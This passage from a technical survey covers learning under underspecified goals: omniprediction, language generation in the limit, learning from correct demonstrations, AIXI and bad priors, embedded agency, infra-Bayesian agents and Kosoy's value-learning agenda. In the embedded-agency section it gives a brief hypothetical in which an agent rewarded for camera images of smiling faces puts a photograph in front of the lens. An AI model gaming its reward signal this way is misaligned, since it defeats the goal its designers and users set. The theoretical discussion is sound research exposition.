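Ordinary training does not give this. In one of their examples, adapted to the weather, the chance of rain is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements. Someone who acts above 0.5 needs the dividing line x₂ = x₁, while the trader, whose threshold is 0.2, needs x₂ = 4x₁. Adjusting the score of a straight-line classifier trained for the first person shifts its line but doesn't change the slope, so it can't produce the line the trader needs.

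Gopalan and colleagues obtained omnipredictors from multicalibration, a condition that came from research on fairness. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being useful. Suppose the air pressure is falling on a quarter of all days, and it rains on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. It then rains on 30% of days overall, so a forecast of 30% every day is calibrated. Suppose also that a trader loses 1 by putting up an awning on a dry day and 4 by leaving it down on a rainy one. A trader who relies on the constant forecast puts the awning up every day and loses 0.7 a day on average. Putting it up only when the pressure is falling reduces the average loss to 0.325. The constant forecast is therefore not an omnipredictor for any class that contains this rule, unless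 δ, the allowed excess loss, is large.

Multicalibration requires calibration within many groups of cases as well as overall. In Gopalan and colleagues' version, the predictor sorts cases into cells and forecasts the average outcome in each cell. It is multicalibrated if, inside the cells, every hypothesis c in C has a covariance of at most α with the outcome. The covariance is the average of c(x)y minus the average of c(x) times the average of y. Let c be 1 when the pressure is falling and 0 otherwise. With all days in one cell, the covariance is 0.225 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. If we sort the days into two cells by pressure, the forecasts become 90% and 10%, and the covariance drops to zero because c no longer varies inside a cell.

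The theorem covers losses that are convex in the action and change by at most B when the action changes by 1. For these, multicalibration gives an omnipredictor with δ = 2αB. Within each cell, replacing any hypothesis's values on rainy days with their average, and its values on dry days with theirs, cannot increase the loss, because the loss is convex. The two averages are almost equal because the covariance is small, so a single constant does almost as well as the hypothesis, and the adjusted forecast is the best constant for the cell.

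Finding suitable cells requires only a weak learner for C, a program that finds a hypothesis slightly better than guessing whenever C contains a fairly good one. Most of the remaining bias is in the choice of C. If C contains only constants, a forecast of 30% every day passes. The theorem also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones, but it does not assume that the true chances belong to C or to any other small class. This makes it stronger than most guarantees that depend on realisability.

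Gopalan and colleagues showed that multicalibration for C can fail to give an omnipredictor when the losses are not convex. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that does cover such losses. It requires ordinary calibration plus multiaccuracy, which means that the forecast errors average to about zero when weighted by any of a set of tests. But in the argument as *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) presents it, the tests combine the hypotheses with the losses, so the designer needs to know in advance which losses people might choose.

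If the outcome is a quantity, predicting one number is not enough to approximate every loss in the family. The mean of a set of taxi fares, for example, does not determine their median. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) describes a predictor that returns enough statistics of the outcome to approximate all of these losses.

Much of the work in 2026 makes omnipredictors cheaper or more general:

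- *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) proves that calibration and multiaccuracy are also enough when there are more than two outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather.
- *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) treats cases that arrive one at a time, and gives methods that are efficient whenever ordinary online learning is.
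- *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) reaches a smoothed form of omniprediction with an algorithm that has no access to the data except through a procedure for multiaccuracy.

Engineers have already used multicalibration in real systems, so this theory is fairly close to practice. The theory's main limit is that someone must have decided what to predict. The trader's loss was unknown during training, but the outcome to predict was known to be whether it would rain. Choosing a photograph for a grandmother involves no such outcome.

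### Generating what one cannot identify

In 1967 Mark Gold studied learning as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a list of candidates. The adversary then presents the language's strings one by one, in any order and with repetitions allowed, but must eventually present every string. The learner names a candidate after each one. It identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, every guess is right. It never sees a string labelled as invalid, and nobody tells it whether a guess was correct.

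Gold proved that, for some simple collections of languages, no learner can be guaranteed to settle eventually on the true one. Suppose integers stand in for strings, and the candidate languages are the set of all integers and, for each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the set of integers from −n upward. An adversary presents 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail when that is the true language. The adversary then presents −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then does the same from −2, and so on. If this continues forever, every integer appears, so the true language is the set of all integers, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

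Producing new members of the same language is easy, because every candidate contains all the positive integers. The learner can output a positive number larger than any it has seen, and it will always be right without knowing which language it faces. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a learner can do something similar for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. From some point on, every string the learner outputs is valid and has not yet been presented by the adversary.

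The easy case works because the strings seen so far guarantee that certain others are valid, but in general there may be no such guarantee. Suppose each candidate is an arithmetic progression plus any finite set of stray numbers. Everything the learner has seen could be strays, so no further number is certain to belong. Trying the candidates in order doesn't work either. If the first candidate is "all integers" and the correct one is "integers from 0 upward", no example contradicts the first candidate, and the learner may keep producing negative numbers for ever.

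Kleinberg and Mullainathan solved this with what they call critical languages. A candidate is consistent if it contains every string seen so far. A consistent candidate is critical if it lies inside every consistent candidate before it in the list. At step t, the algorithm takes the last critical one among the first t candidates and outputs its first unseen string.

To see why this works, suppose the true language is candidate number z. Each earlier candidate either contains the whole true language or lacks one of its strings. If it lacks one, the adversary must eventually present that string, which rules the candidate out. There are only finitely many earlier candidates, so after some step the true language lies inside all those that remain, and it stays critical from then on. Any critical candidate further down the list must lie inside the true language, so the algorithm's output is valid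 whether it comes from the true language or from a later candidate. It may be impossible for any program to check whether one infinite set lies inside another, but a version of the algorithm compares only finite parts of the sets, which get larger over time. This version only needs a way to check whether a given candidate contains a given string.

The remaining bias is the list of possible languages. Without such a list, an adversary can defeat any fixed method of generating strings by excluding each of the method's outputs from the language and presenting other strings instead, much as Putnam's adversary defeats any computable predictor. The resulting language is infinite, and every output is invalid. The bias is very broad, since a countable list can contain every language that some program can recognise, but the list still leaves out almost all sets of strings.

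The guarantee is also weak, because it doesn't limit how many examples the learner may need, and the learner never finds out that it has started to succeed. A finite collection of candidates allows a stronger guarantee: the learner can make every output valid after seeing a fixed number of different examples, and that number depends only on the collection. If users supply prompts, no fixed number may be enough. Suppose two candidates both contain every string that begins with "a", but one also contains the odd-length strings that begin with "b" and the other contains the even-length ones. A learner that has seen only "a" strings, however many, can only guess how to continue the prompt "b".

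### The price in breadth

An algorithm can produce only valid outputs and still cover almost none of the language. Suppose the first candidate is the set of all positive integers. The later candidates, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each contain the numbers from 1 to n and all multiples of 10^n. The first candidate is the true language, and the adversary presents 1 twice, then 2, 3, 4 and so on. At step 4 the learner has seen 1, 2 and 3. The fourth candidate contains only these numbers and the multiples of 1,000, and it is critical, so the algorithm outputs 1,000. Its next outputs are 10,000 and 100,000.

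A learner that eventually listed every unseen valid string and no invalid ones would reveal which language it was learning, so such a listing is impossible wherever identification is impossible. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) calls this kind of listing exact breadth, and traces what is achievable to a condition that Dana Angluin published in 1980. The condition requires each language to have a finite "tell-tale" subset, chosen so that no other candidate containing the subset lies entirely within the language. In the collection from Gold's game, the set of all integers has no tell-tale. If the smallest number in a finite subset is −5, for example, the candidate "from −5 upward" contains that subset but leaves out the integers below −5.

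Density is a less strict measure. We put the strings of the true language in a fixed order and ask what fraction of the first N the algorithm ever outputs, as N grows. In the example with powers of ten, this fraction falls to zero. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proves that a different algorithm keeps it above a fixed positive level for every countable collection. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) reports that this level was 1/8 and explains why no algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2. The adversary can present about half the strings before the algorithm outputs them, even if the algorithm knows the language.

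*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that 1/2 is achievable for every countable collection. But an average over the whole language can hide long stretches of the language from which the algorithm outputs very little. The same paper proves that for some collections, every algorithm that eventually produces only valid strings must leave such holes, which can be arbitrarily large. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) studies how much local breadth an algorithm can still guarantee. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives a collection for which allowing invalid output, in any amount, does not improve breadth.

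This setting is far from that of practical language models. Real training text contains errors, whereas the adversary presents only valid strings. A valid string may also be useless. Kleinberg and Mullainathan claim that generation is possible in principle without statistical regularities in the text, but their proof covers only a learner with unlimited time. They do not suggest that developers should ignore such regularities.

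### Learning from correct demonstrations

A mathematical statement can have many valid proofs, and a student who finds any one of them has solved the problem, but textbooks usually print only one. Similarly, a prompt can have many good answers, but in supervised fine-tuning developers train a language model on one answer to each prompt. They usually use maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the highest probability to the demonstrated answers.

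Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, studied what a learner can learn from examples of correct answers. In the simplest version of their model, an unknown test marks each answer to each question as correct or incorrect. The learner sees randomly drawn questions, each paired with one of its correct answers, chosen by a demonstrator, and must then answer new questions correctly. The researchers assume that the test belongs to a known finite class R, but they assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among the correct answers.

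Maximum likelihood can fail here because it fits the demonstrator's choice among correct answers. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers and two candidate tests of correctness. The true test accepts answers 1 to 11, and the other accepts answer 1 and answers 12 to 20. The demonstrator always gives answer 1. If the learner assumes the demonstrator picks evenly among correct answers, answer 1 has probability 1/11 under the true test and 1/10 under the other. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the wrong test, and more demonstrations favour that test even more strongly. The learner then picks evenly among the ten answers the wrong test accepts and is right 10% of the time, although always giving answer 1 would have been right under both tests.

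A more flexible model of the demonstrator fails in another way. Suppose every question can be answered "yes" or "no", and the learner is choosing between two tests of correctness. The first accepts only "no", and the second accepts both answers. If the first test is the true one, every demonstration is "no", which also fits the second. A learner that allows any habit of choosing among correct answers may pick the second test without lowering the likelihood, and then answer "yes" to every new question. Maximum likelihood does work if the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a small known class, but Joshi and colleagues consider it more reasonable to model what makes a solution correct than how particular students write.

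Their own method does not try to find the true test. It gives every test in R a weight of 1 and then repeats these steps:

1. For a new question, choose the answer whose accepting tests have the highest total weight.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of every test that rejects it to zero.
3. Double the weight of every test that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer.

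Suppose there are eight tests, each with weight 1. Three accept only the learner's answer, two accept only the demonstration, two accept both and one accepts neither. The four that reject the demonstration drop to zero, the two that accept only the demonstration double, and the total weight falls from 8 to 6. The total can never rise, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight, so doubling never adds more weight than was removed. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the true test accepts only the demonstration, so its weight doubles. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of |R|, the number of candidate tests, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidate tests, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many answers are possible, even though it is never told when it has made one.

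For questions drawn at random, the number of demonstrations needed for an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, grows in proportion to

(log|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε

This resembles the PAC bound for a finite hypothesis class, with tests of correctness in place of hypotheses. The bias lies in the choice of R, and the guarantee applies only if R contains the true test. The learner also doesn't reliably learn what the demonstrator wants, so it avoids the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour instead of solving it.

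When demonstrators make mistakes, as real ones do, the aim is to do almost as well as the demonstrator, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/ε². Chakraborty and Ma (2026) found in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that this growth returns to 1/ε if the learner may give two or more answers and the best one counts. Suppose only one of two answers is correct, and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. A learner allowed one answer needs thousands of demonstrations to tell which the demonstrator favours, but a learner allowed two can give both. Giving several answers helps only if somebody can recognise the correct one afterwards, for example by running a program or a proof checker.

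Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, extended the theory to infinite classes in which each question has at most ℓ correct answers. They found that demonstrations can be much less informative than other feedback. In one example, the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. Under all but one of the candidate rules, 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under the remaining rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner that can ask a checker once whether 1 is correct knows whether to answer 1 or 2 from then on. But if a demonstrator never gives answer 1, the learner can't tell which kind of rule applies, however many demonstrations it sees. Answer 1 may then always be wrong, while choosing between 2 and 3 on a new question may be no better than a coin toss.

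A demonstrator may show only answers that several candidates have in common, so the learner has to find answers that are correct under all of them. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, when the set of possible answers is finite, a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when a learner that sees every correct answer can learn the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 candidates. Even then, the number of demonstrations may have to grow as 1/ε^ℓ, where ε is the error. With three correct answers per question (ℓ = 3), halving the error can take eight times as many demonstrations, compared with roughly twice as many for a learner that sees every correct answer.

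These results are relevant to fine-tuning, but they do not yet provide a replacement for maximum likelihood. As written, Joshi and colleagues' method stores a weight for every test in R. If the tests are neural networks, their number is exponential in the number of parameters. The researchers expect that simplified versions could be practical, but they leave open which class of tests to use and whether the method would beat imitation on real language models. The examples with 20 answers and with "yes" and "no" are worst cases, so they do not show how often imitation fails in practice.

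### Which part of the specification is missing

| Setting | What the learner does without | What somebody must still supply | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction | The loss, until after training | An outcome to predict, a family of losses and a hypothesis class | For each loss, results close to those of the best hypothesis in the class |
| Generation in the limit | The identity of the language, invalid examples and any probability distribution | A countable list that contains the language | Only valid new strings after some unknown point |
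| Correct demonstrations | The test of correctness, and all but one of the correct answers to each question | A class that contains the test, and questions from a fixed distribution | A low error rate after a number of demonstrations that grows with log\|R\| |

Each setting uses a class of possibilities, but the classes serve different purposes. An omnipredictor is only compared with the members of its class, so a poor class makes the guarantee less valuable but not false. In the other two settings, the class must contain the truth. The grandmother's photograph is closest to the last setting, because the pictures already on her wall are demonstrations of what she likes. To learn from them, someone would first have to list the standards she might be applying.

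## Formal models of agents that face unknown problems

An agent, unlike a weather forecaster, affects the world it is predicting, and its actions determine what it can learn. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its environment. AIXI predicts the results of its actions by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Later researchers have tried to fix this model or find alternatives to it.

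### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

AIXI lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing the next action in one line:

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that responds to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. This excludes programs that contradict the past and gives more weight to the shorter ones among the rest. The alternating maxima and sums describe planning. AIXI computes what it would do in the last cycle after every possible history, then works backwards to the present.

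Suppose AIXI faces a machine with two buttons. Button A has always given a reward of 0.5, and AIXI has never pressed B. Two programs fit this history: a 10-bit program in which B gives nothing, and a 12-bit program in which B gives 1. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), or 80% and 20% after scaling. With one press left, the expected reward is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. With ten presses left, always pressing A yields 5, but trying B once and then keeping the better button yields an expected 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6. AIXI therefore tries B, even though it was not explicitly programmed to experiment.

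Only the environment is unknown here, and it can be anything that a program can simulate. The designer fixes the possible actions and observations, the lifetime, the universal machine and the reward. A reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise is enough for chess, but somebody would first have to define a score for the grandmother's photograph.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to measure intelligence, which they take to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

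Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected reward of π in the environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of ν. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. However, no program can compute either AIXI or the score exactly, and Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledges that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Programs that approximate AIXI have learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

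The weights also need a justification. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects it as a basis for the definition. As with Solomonoff induction, what counts as simple depends on the choice of universal machine, and this choice matters much more for an agent than for a predictor.

### How a bad prior becomes permanent

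In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the wrong universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy for ever. Their construction adds a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but never gives reward again once the agent deviates. Suppose the policy is "always press A" and this world has ten times as much weight as all the ordinary hypotheses together. With ten presses left, the added world lowers the value of trying B to 5.6/11, or about 0.5, while pressing A is still worth 5. AIXI therefore never presses B, even if B would give a reward of 1 every time.

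More experience does not help, because the threatening world and the ordinary hypotheses predict the same payments for A, so pressing A leaves their relative weights unchanged. Data would correct a predictor with a bad prior, since they arrive whatever it predicts, and its extra loss would be only a few bits. AIXI learns to predict the results only of actions it takes. The theorem covers every computable policy, and AIXI abandons the policy only when it expects almost no reward from continuing.

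So an AIXI built on one machine can have nearly the lowest possible score on a measure built on another. For example, we can choose the second machine so that the measure gives 99.9% of its weight to a world where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. We can also choose a machine that makes "do nothing" close to the most intelligent policy by this measure.

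In 2012, Hutter called AIXI "complete" because its definition specifies the prior, which Bayesian statistics in general leaves open. In 2015, Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. They considered requiring any acceptable machine and some reference machine to have short interpreters for each other, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine. AIXI had also been proven Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

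One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. Another method, BayesExp, eventually performs as well on average as the best policy, whichever universal machine is used, but it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer make a difference, since all policies are then equally good.

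### Is any agent simply "general"?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that nobody can call an agent generally intelligent without saying for which tasks. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance, and limits on time, memory and other resources. The agent must meet nine requirements, such as adapting quickly and using tools. The first is breadth, which requires a probability of at least 1 − δ of succeeding on a randomly drawn task.

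By the central theorem, an agent that succeeds at one task and fails at another is general under a distribution concentrated on the first task but not under one concentrated on the second. Majumdar adds that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof requires a change larger than δ. If δ is 5%, an agent that succeeds on every current task stops being general only when more than 5% of the tasks are replaced by ones it fails.

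The paper's claim that an AI system cannot certify its own generality is less secure. It relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem concerns programs without a time limit, whereas Majumdar's agents have a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks and we can simulate each of them, we can test the agent by running it on all of them. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a test that is right about every agent, and a proof about a particular agent may still exist.

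The basic point about relativity still holds despite these objections, and it also applies to Legg and Hutter's measure. They use one distribution over all tasks instead of selecting particular ones, but the choice of universal machine determines how much weight each task gets. François Chollet's measure, which scores how efficiently a system learns new skills, also depends on a chosen range of tasks.

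### An agent that is part of its world

AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. A real agent runs on hardware that is part of its environment. The questions this raises are usually called embedded agency, after a 2019 paper by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) illustrates the difference with a box of ten prizes. An agent can easily take one prize, but taking all ten requires a long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. The reward therefore depends on how the agent computes its action as well as on the action itself. AIXI's environments receive only the action, so none of them can represent this game.

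A second difficulty is specifying the goal. A capable agent rewarded whenever its camera shows smiling faces may put a photograph in front of the lens, because its reward depends on what it observes, not on what happens. Soares therefore asks how to define a goal in terms of the world. In his example, the goal is to make diamond, specified as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that produce sensor readings, and nobody knows how to find the atoms in such a program. The task is even harder if the machine discovers that matter is not quite made of what we call atoms.

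The agent's world is also bigger than the agent. Suppose we make AIXI computable by having it consider only programs that take at most t steps between observations. An agent that runs many such programs needs more than t steps, so any world that contains it does too. The agent therefore assigns zero probability to the world it lives in.

The same problem arises between equals. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock, paper, scissors repeatedly, and each assumes that the other uses some program that takes at most 1,000 steps per move. To learn to beat every such program, each may need more than 1,000 steps, which would make both assumptions false. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the general form as the "grain of truth" problem of finding a natural class of strategies that contains its own best learners. Researchers have made progress using reflective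 oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about agents that use the same device, but the problem is still open.

Finally, an agent can make mistakes that later learning cannot make up for. For example, it might have to choose between two doors that lock behind it. In one possible world the left door leads to a lifetime of reward and the right door to none, and in another the doors are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in will lose, on average, at least half of the available reward in at least one of them.

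### Regret bounds as a test

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion, has worked since at least 2018 on what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, the most developed attempt to repair AIXI. She aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that would let researchers prove that an AI system pursues its user's values.

In this approach, a good formalisation should come with a regret bound. An agent's regret is the total reward that the best policy for the true environment would earn, minus the total the agent earns. A useful bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero. If no agent can have such a bound, the formal problem is impossible to solve, and we need to change the class of environments or the standard of success. No agent can have such a bound for the two doors, or for the class of all computable environments, which includes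 them.

Excluding traps does not ensure that an agent can learn quickly, even when what it must learn has a short description. Suppose the only reward comes from typing a secret password of 20 binary digits, and the agent can try as often as it likes. No mistake is permanent, and the password takes only about 20 bits to describe, but the agent will need about half a million attempts on average. Kosoy suggests treating the password as luck rather than as knowledge that a good agent should be expected to acquire, but a bound that makes this distinction is still a proposal.

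The remaining difficulty is that the true environment may not be among the hypotheses. Learning theorists usually drop the assumption that it is, called realisability, and compare the learner with the best policy in a given class. Agents often cannot match that policy, or can do so only after very high regret. Kosoy and Pathak note that when the agent sees only the result of what it did, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million unrelated policies.

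### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis need not describe the environment completely. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over the results of each action, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions, called a credal set. An imagined adversary may pick a different member of the set each time, and the agent chooses the action whose worst case is best.

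Suppose an ice-cream seller chooses each morning between the beach and the station. The table shows the range of possible average daily earnings, in euros, under each of two hypotheses.

| | Beach | Station | Best guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 30 to 90 | 50 to 60 | 50, at the station |
| Hypothesis 2 | 70 to 90 | 20 to 60 | 70, at the beach |

If the seller knew that hypothesis 1 was true, the infra-Bayesian choice would be the station. Someone who treated all averages in each range as equally likely would expect 60 at the beach and 55 at the station, and would choose the beach.

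The seller does not know which hypothesis is true, but can start by acting on the more promising one and going to the beach. If the beach earns 80 euros a day, both hypotheses remain possible and the seller never finds out which is right. The seller doesn't need to know, because 80 is more than either hypothesis guarantees. If the beach earns only 40 a day, the seller eventually has to reject hypothesis 2 and moves to the station. After 20 days at the beach, the regret is 20 × (50 − 40) = 200 euros. It will not grow much after that, because under hypothesis 1 the station earns at least 50 a day on average.

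Neither hypothesis explains why earnings vary. The cause could be the weather, a rival or somebody who predicts where the seller will go. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can therefore be true even when the world is too complicated for the agent to simulate. Alice and Bob each need only include the hypothesis that the other player may do anything. Each can then guarantee an even score on average by choosing moves at random.

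In exchange, the agent is held to a weaker standard. If the seller earns 55 a day at the station when the beach would have brought in 90, the shortfall does not count as infra-Bayesian regret, because hypothesis 1 did not guarantee the 90. A hypothesis that allows any outcome is always true but guarantees nothing, so the agent still depends on having a hypothesis class that contains a description both true and informative. Planning for the worst case may be sensible in dangerous settings, but elsewhere it can miss good opportunities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that such agents have an advantage in worst-case performance, which is what they plan for, but this result does not establish how they compare on average.

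### What is proved, and how fast a learner can be

The firmest results concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only what that option produces. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave an algorithm for a large class of infra-Bayesian bandits, with regret that grows as √T over T rounds. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extended the theory to settings that include reinforcement learning with a small, known set of states. Neither result guarantees that a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time.

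Kosoy and Pathak supplied one in October 2026 for a special case. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the chosen arm x to the average outcome y:

Cy + Bx + d = 0

The equations may determine only part of y. For example, they might fix the sum of two quantities and let the adversary choose their difference.

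The learner keeps a region of arm and outcome combinations that it has learned to treat as possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case, penalising outcomes far from this region instead of forbidding them. It plays that arm until the average outcome clearly contradicts the region, then enlarges the region and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so the number of enlargements grows only as the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a regret bound of T^(2/3) for a learner that plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds. With their notes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the bound to √T. Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can do better by more than a logarithmic factor, because ordinary linear bandits, a special case, already require regret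 of order √T.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that have none today. This happens if the outcomes are proportions that add up to 1, if the arms come from a general region with flat faces, or if the equations take a slightly more complicated form. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. Their efficient learner is a real advance, but it covers a very narrow family of problems.

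### A simplicity prior that a computer can use

A general agent needs hypotheses about much more than linear bandits, and it needs to favour some over others. Solomonoff's prior is broad enough, but even its computable approximations are far too slow. Kosoy is therefore looking for a language in which short descriptions correspond to environments that an agent can handle efficiently.

The language has to exploit structure. Twenty objects with ten states each have 10^20 joint states, far too many to list. But if the objects do not affect each other, twenty small tables describe them completely. One of Kosoy's candidate languages builds environments from parts that do not interact and from processes on different timescales. For this language, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the length of the description. However, most things in the world do interact. Kosoy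 also thinks deep learning may already use a suitable prior, which would make it important to find out exactly what inductive bias neural networks have.

In *Learning Theory*, a list of research questions, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks researchers for a computable "Occam-style prior or hypothesis language" that allows both optimal planning and the calculation of expected regret in time polynomial in description length. AISI wants guarantees that apply to systems running on real hardware, not only to idealised ones such as Solomonoff induction. It says it knows of no prior work on this question, although it names two of Kosoy's languages as possible examples.

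### Working out what a user values

Kosoy's proposal for learning a user's values starts from a measure of how strongly a policy π seems to pursue a goal:

g(π) = max over U and M of [K(π′) − K(U, M)]

U is a possible utility function, which scores entire histories, and M is a universal machine that represents the agent's prior. π′ is the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, as measured by U and M, and K is again the length of the shortest description. The score is high if the goal is easy to describe but even the simplest policy that achieves it as well as π does has a long description.

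Suppose the goal of winning at chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, including the prior, and no program shorter than 10,000 bits plays as well as a certain player. The goal of winning then scores 9,000, the difference between the two. The goal "do exactly what this player does" is about as long as the player's policy, so it scores about zero. The goal of losing at chess scores below zero, because a very short program that resigns at once is better at losing than the player. The measure thus rules out the habit explanation and the reversed-goal explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann could not exclude by simplicity alone. It does so by assuming that agents are good at getting what they want, which is the kind of normative assumption they said we need.

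The full proposal, which Kosoy has called physicalist superimitation and later computational superimitation, is still informal. The machine's hypotheses would be about which computations the universe is running, rather than about its own sensors. It would search those computations for agents and identify its user as the one with whom it had exchanged signals most directly when it was switched on. It would then use greater computing power to pursue the goals that user had before it was switched on, so it would gain nothing by changing what the user wants. As in an assistance game, the machine has to infer the goal, but no designer has to specify which part of the world is the human.

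Hardly any of this has been proved. Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent determines its utility function, apart from local changes of scale. The conjecture is false as stated, because we can change the utility of histories that follow an action the agent never takes without changing what the agent does. A weaker version might still be true. Kosoy also acknowledges that the measure can be expected to identify a goal exactly only if the agent pursues it perfectly, in which case nobody could improve on the agent. For people, who make mistakes, the proposal needs a bound on how far the inferred goal can be from the real one, and no such bound exists yet.

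### Doing without a fixed problem

AIXI and infra-Bayesian agents both have a fixed standard of success. The AI researcher Pei Wang rejects this starting point. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system working under these conditions has limited computing power, must respond in real time and has to accept tasks its designer did not foresee. Its answer to a question is the best it has found so far, and may change if it gets more time.

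Wang's own system, NARS, records how much evidence it has for each belief. If w pieces of evidence bear on a statement and w⁺ of them support it, the statement has

frequency = w⁺/w and confidence = w/(w + 1)

With three successes in four trials, the frequency is 0.75 and the confidence 0.8. Confidence never reaches 1, so every belief remains open to revision. The system also derives new goals from old ones, and the new goals can remain after the original ones are gone.

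In Wang's view, AIXI solves a different problem from the one minds face, because deciding what to ignore is a large part of intelligence and AIXI ignores nothing. The enormous amount of computation needed to approximate Solomonoff induction supports this objection. Hutter argues that the lack of an agreed formal definition has led to endless circular arguments, and that an ideal gives practical systems something to aim for. This is a fair reply, since Wang's definition does not specify how well a system must adapt and offers no counterpart to a regret bound. NARS also has an inductive bias, in its inference rules and in the constant 1 in its confidence formula, which determines how quickly confidence grows with evidence.

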